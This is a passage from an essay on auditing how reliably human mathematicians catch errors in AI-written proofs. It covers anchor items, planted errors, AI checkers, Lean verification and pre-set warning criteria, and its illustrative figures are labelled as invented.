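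This gives systems a reason not to submit an answer. If a correct proof earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, a system trying to maximize its score should submit a proof only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. In June, it had nothing to lose by guessing. Anthropic's October entry, Siege, submitted nothing for five of the ten problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*. The wrong proofs that referees saw in October were therefore probably more selected than those they saw in June. They also concerned different problems with longer solutions. *From Solvers to Research* rightly advises against pooling the two batches into a single success rate.

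First Proof could have linked the batches by mixing a few June answers in with the October ones and seeing how the new referees scored them. But it had already published the June answers and referee reports for transparency, so a referee could have looked up the earlier verdicts. An auditor who wants to reuse proofs has to withhold some of this material.

### Using anchor items

Anchor items, the altered proofs that an auditor reuses unchanged, make repeated audits comparable only if the rest of the audit also stays the same.

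1. Set aside about ten altered proofs from the first audit, varied in field, length and subtlety. Avoid errors that every reviewer caught, which can't reveal an improvement, and errors that every reviewer missed, which can't reveal a decline. Save the typeset files, clean versions, model diagnoses and scoring rules.
2. Keep the anchors secret. Reviewers still have a right to see the errors they missed, so the consent form should say that the auditor will show them some errors on a screen, without handing over the file, and ask them to keep the details confidential. Nobody should review the same anchor twice.
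3. Before each audit, search for the theorems again, and retire any anchor whose theorem has appeared in print.
4. Write new items for each generation of models. Both the host proofs and the natural errors that serve as patterns should come from current systems.
5. Give every reviewer anchors and new items in random order, along with clean controls from both periods. Keep the pay, the instructions, the time allowed and the share of altered proofs the same as in the first audit.
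6. Have the current scorers rescore some reports from the first audit, without telling them which ones are old.
7. Turn some of the new items into anchors for the next audit, because the oldest ones will eventually leak or start to look dated.

Giving reviewers the same time in each audit could mean ten hours per proof or half an hour per page. Fixing the time per proof shows how much reviewers can do in a limited time as proofs get longer, while fixing the time per page makes it easier to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. Either works if the auditor uses the same rule in every audit.

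A drawback of fixed instructions is that reviewers who expect planted errors in every audit will be on guard there, even if they are growing complacent in their ordinary work. An organization that reviews AI proofs all year can watch for complacency by adding a few anchors to the proofs its reviewers ordinarily check.

### An example with two audits

Suppose an auditor runs the test in 2027 and again in 2028, with these detection rates:

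| | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor items | 60% | 60% |
| New items, based on that year's models | 55% | 35% |

Suppose also that each figure comes from 200 reviews, which makes chance an unlikely explanation for the fall. (With 40 reviews each, it could easily be luck.)

The same reviewers read both kinds of proof under the same conditions. If they had been busier, less skilled or less motivated in 2028, or if the scorers had been stricter, the anchor rate should have fallen too. Several explanations remain:

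- The new errors are harder to notice.
- The new proofs are longer or more technical.
- The new proofs come from fields that the reviewers know less well.
- Reviewers trust the newer systems' writing more.
- Reviewers have got worse at checking proofs in general, but some of them had heard about the anchors, which kept that rate up.

Two extra sets of altered proofs would help separate the first two explanations. The auditor plants the 2027 kinds of error in 2028 proofs, and the 2028 kinds in 2027 proofs. If reviewers find 57% of the older kinds in the newer proofs but 38% of the newer kinds in the older proofs, the change in the errors is mostly responsible. If the figures are reversed, the change in the proofs is mostly responsible. To test the effect of length, the auditor can compare new items with anchors of about the same page count, or give some reviewers more time.

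If reviewers catch fewer planted errors because the errors are harder, the fall may still reflect a real problem. If the AI systems' own errors have become harder in the same way, experts are catching fewer of those too, even though their skill hasn't changed. But if only the auditor's planted errors have become harder, the fall is not evidence about real proofs. The anchor rate is a check on whether the reviewers have changed, and the new items test whether they can still cope with current proofs.

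If both rates fall by about the same amount, the most likely cause is a change in the reviewers, their working conditions or the scoring. If the anchor rate rises while the rate on new errors stays level, the anchors may have leaked, or reviewers may have improved just fast enough to keep up with harder errors. A fall in the anchor rate alone would be more surprising. It might mean that reviewers have grown used to the newer systems' style, or that the new planted errors are too easy.

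### When planted errors go out of date

An auditor could avoid much of this trouble by using only anchors, but the test would gradually become less representative of the proofs that reviewers receive. As AI systems get better at checking their own work, their remaining errors become rarer and less like the old ones.

A change in the checking procedure alone can change which errors remain in AI-written proofs. In one experiment in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, AI agents working on First Proof's June problems judged their own intermediate results and rejected only 3 of 831. A separate AI verifier later reread 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20, or about 10%. The researchers did not choose the 206 at random, so the error rate among all the accepted results could be quite different, and the verifier may have made mistakes.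 Still, a system that used the separate verifier from the start would leave a different set of errors in its finished proofs.

Referees found a wrong, irrelevant or invented citation in at least a third of the June submissions. In October, First Proof reported that frontier models cited the literature substantially better than before, although only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions had adequate citations. Some of the other six may only have failed to credit earlier work, which wouldn't make a proof wrong. The auditor should therefore recount each type of natural error for every new generation of models, rather than assume that false citations are still as common or have disappeared.

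That count takes more work as errors become rarer. Public tests may also lag behind the strongest systems. Harvard FAS reports that First Proof's organizers turned down offers to test companies' most advanced internal models in the second batch. The companies would have to supply errors from those models, preferably with the drafts.

Lean also affects which proofs most need human readers. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 42% of OpenAI's 372 October results came with a complete Lean proof. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), which analyzed solutions submitted to a mathematics challenge, found that written proofs were more often correct when their accompanying Lean code was more complete. But the first correct solutions to three of the questions had no Lean version, so its absence is not a sign of error. If more proofs come with Lean versions each year,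 the ones left for human readers may be increasingly unusual in field and difficulty. New items should resemble the proofs that experts still have to read.

### Reviewers who use AI or Lean

Many reviewers will use AI checkers, and an audit that allows this measures the whole process of review. That is often what an organization wants to know. But the overall detection rate can rise while the expert contributes less and less, as in these invented results for new items:

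| | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 55% | 35% |
| AI checker alone | 40% | 70% |
| Expert with the AI checker | 65% | 75% |

An auditor who tested only the combination would see an improvement from 65% to 75%. The other rows show that the expert added 25 percentage points to the checker's rate in the first audit and only 5 in the second. The process now depends almost entirely on the checker, which may be much better at finding planted errors than natural ones.

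The auditor therefore needs a separate group of experts working without AI, chosen at random from the same pool, and should also run the checker by itself. The unaided group will become harder to maintain, because mathematicians who always work with AI may be out of practice without it, and some will use it anyway. Asking them afterwards what they used is better than assuming they followed the rules.

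The checker's settings also matter. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, the checker can examine a proof several times in parallel and accept it only if every run accepts it. Extra runs catch more errors but raise more false alarms. Suppose one run catches an error 40% of the time and wrongly objects to a correct proof 5% of the time. If the runs were independent, eight of them would catch 98% of errors and object to 34% of correct proofs. Real runs tend to miss the same errors, so the gain would be smaller, but switching from one run to eight could still make the same reviewers look like a better generation.

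For each review, the auditor should record the model, the prompt, the number of runs and the tool's full output, because a verdict alone can be misleading. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system in which three AI verifiers judged an incorrect proof. Two found fault with the mathematics, while the third returned a technical error. The system stored that error as a rejection, so the saved record was identical to a unanimous rejection. In an audit, an auditor could count a crash like that as a detection, or a reviewer could reject a sound proof because of it.

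Companies also replace their models, so the auditor can't keep using the same version for years. Before an old version disappears, the auditor should have it and its replacement check the same anchors, in a setting where the provider doesn't keep the files.

A reviewer who relies on a paper's Lean code could approve the paper without checking its argument. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge examined OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and found that the Lean code did not correspond to the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times. Hansen thought the code probably did contain a valid solution, and OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs. In an audit, reviewers can translate doubtful steps into Lean themselves, but their reports should specify which steps they translated and which they only read.

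### Deciding in advance what counts as a warning

With so many possible explanations, an auditor who looks at the results first could find a reason to dismiss almost any decline, or to announce one. The auditor should publish the criteria before anyone scores the second audit's reports. One reasonable rule is to issue a warning if all of the following are true for fatal errors and experts working alone:

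- The detection rate for new items has fallen by at least 15 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for the change excludes zero.
- The whole 95% interval for the current rate is below 50%, so reviewers probably miss more than half of the errors.
- Sensitivity (d′) has fallen too, which suggests that reviewers haven't merely become more reluctant to object.
- The detection rate for natural errors from current models is also lower than it was for those from earlier models.

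The invented audits in 2027 and 2028 meet the first two conditions. The interval for the 35% rate would be about 27% to 44% after allowing for repeated reviews by the same people. The auditor would still need the false alarm rates and the results for natural errors before issuing a warning.

The strongest evidence that reviewers' detection is not failing would be that they find natural errors in current proofs as often as they did in earlier ones. A decline in the detection of planted errors would then mean that those had become harder to find in a way that natural errors had not. There would also be less reason for a warning if the decline vanished once the scorers applied the same standard to old and new reports, or if it appeared in only one field. If the decline disappears when reviewers get more time, they can still find the errors, but the organization has to pay for more hours.

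The anchor rate then helps identify a remedy. If it is steady, the proofs have probably become too hard for the reviewers, and more time, specialists closer to the topic or formal checks may help. If it has fallen as well, the organization should first look at whom it recruits and how much work it gives them.

An annual audit may be too slow. First Proof ran three batches between February and October 2026 and plans the next for January 2027. Its leading systems used new models in October. Auditing twice a year would cost more but could reveal a decline sooner. A sensible compromise is to treat one bad result as a reason to investigate and a second as a warning.

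Criteria this specific would also let people make forecasts that they can later check. For example, they could forecast whether specialists working alone will find fewer than half of the fatal planted errors in the December 2027 audit. Organizations could use these forecasts to decide how many reviewers to recruit and whether to start paying for more formal proofs.
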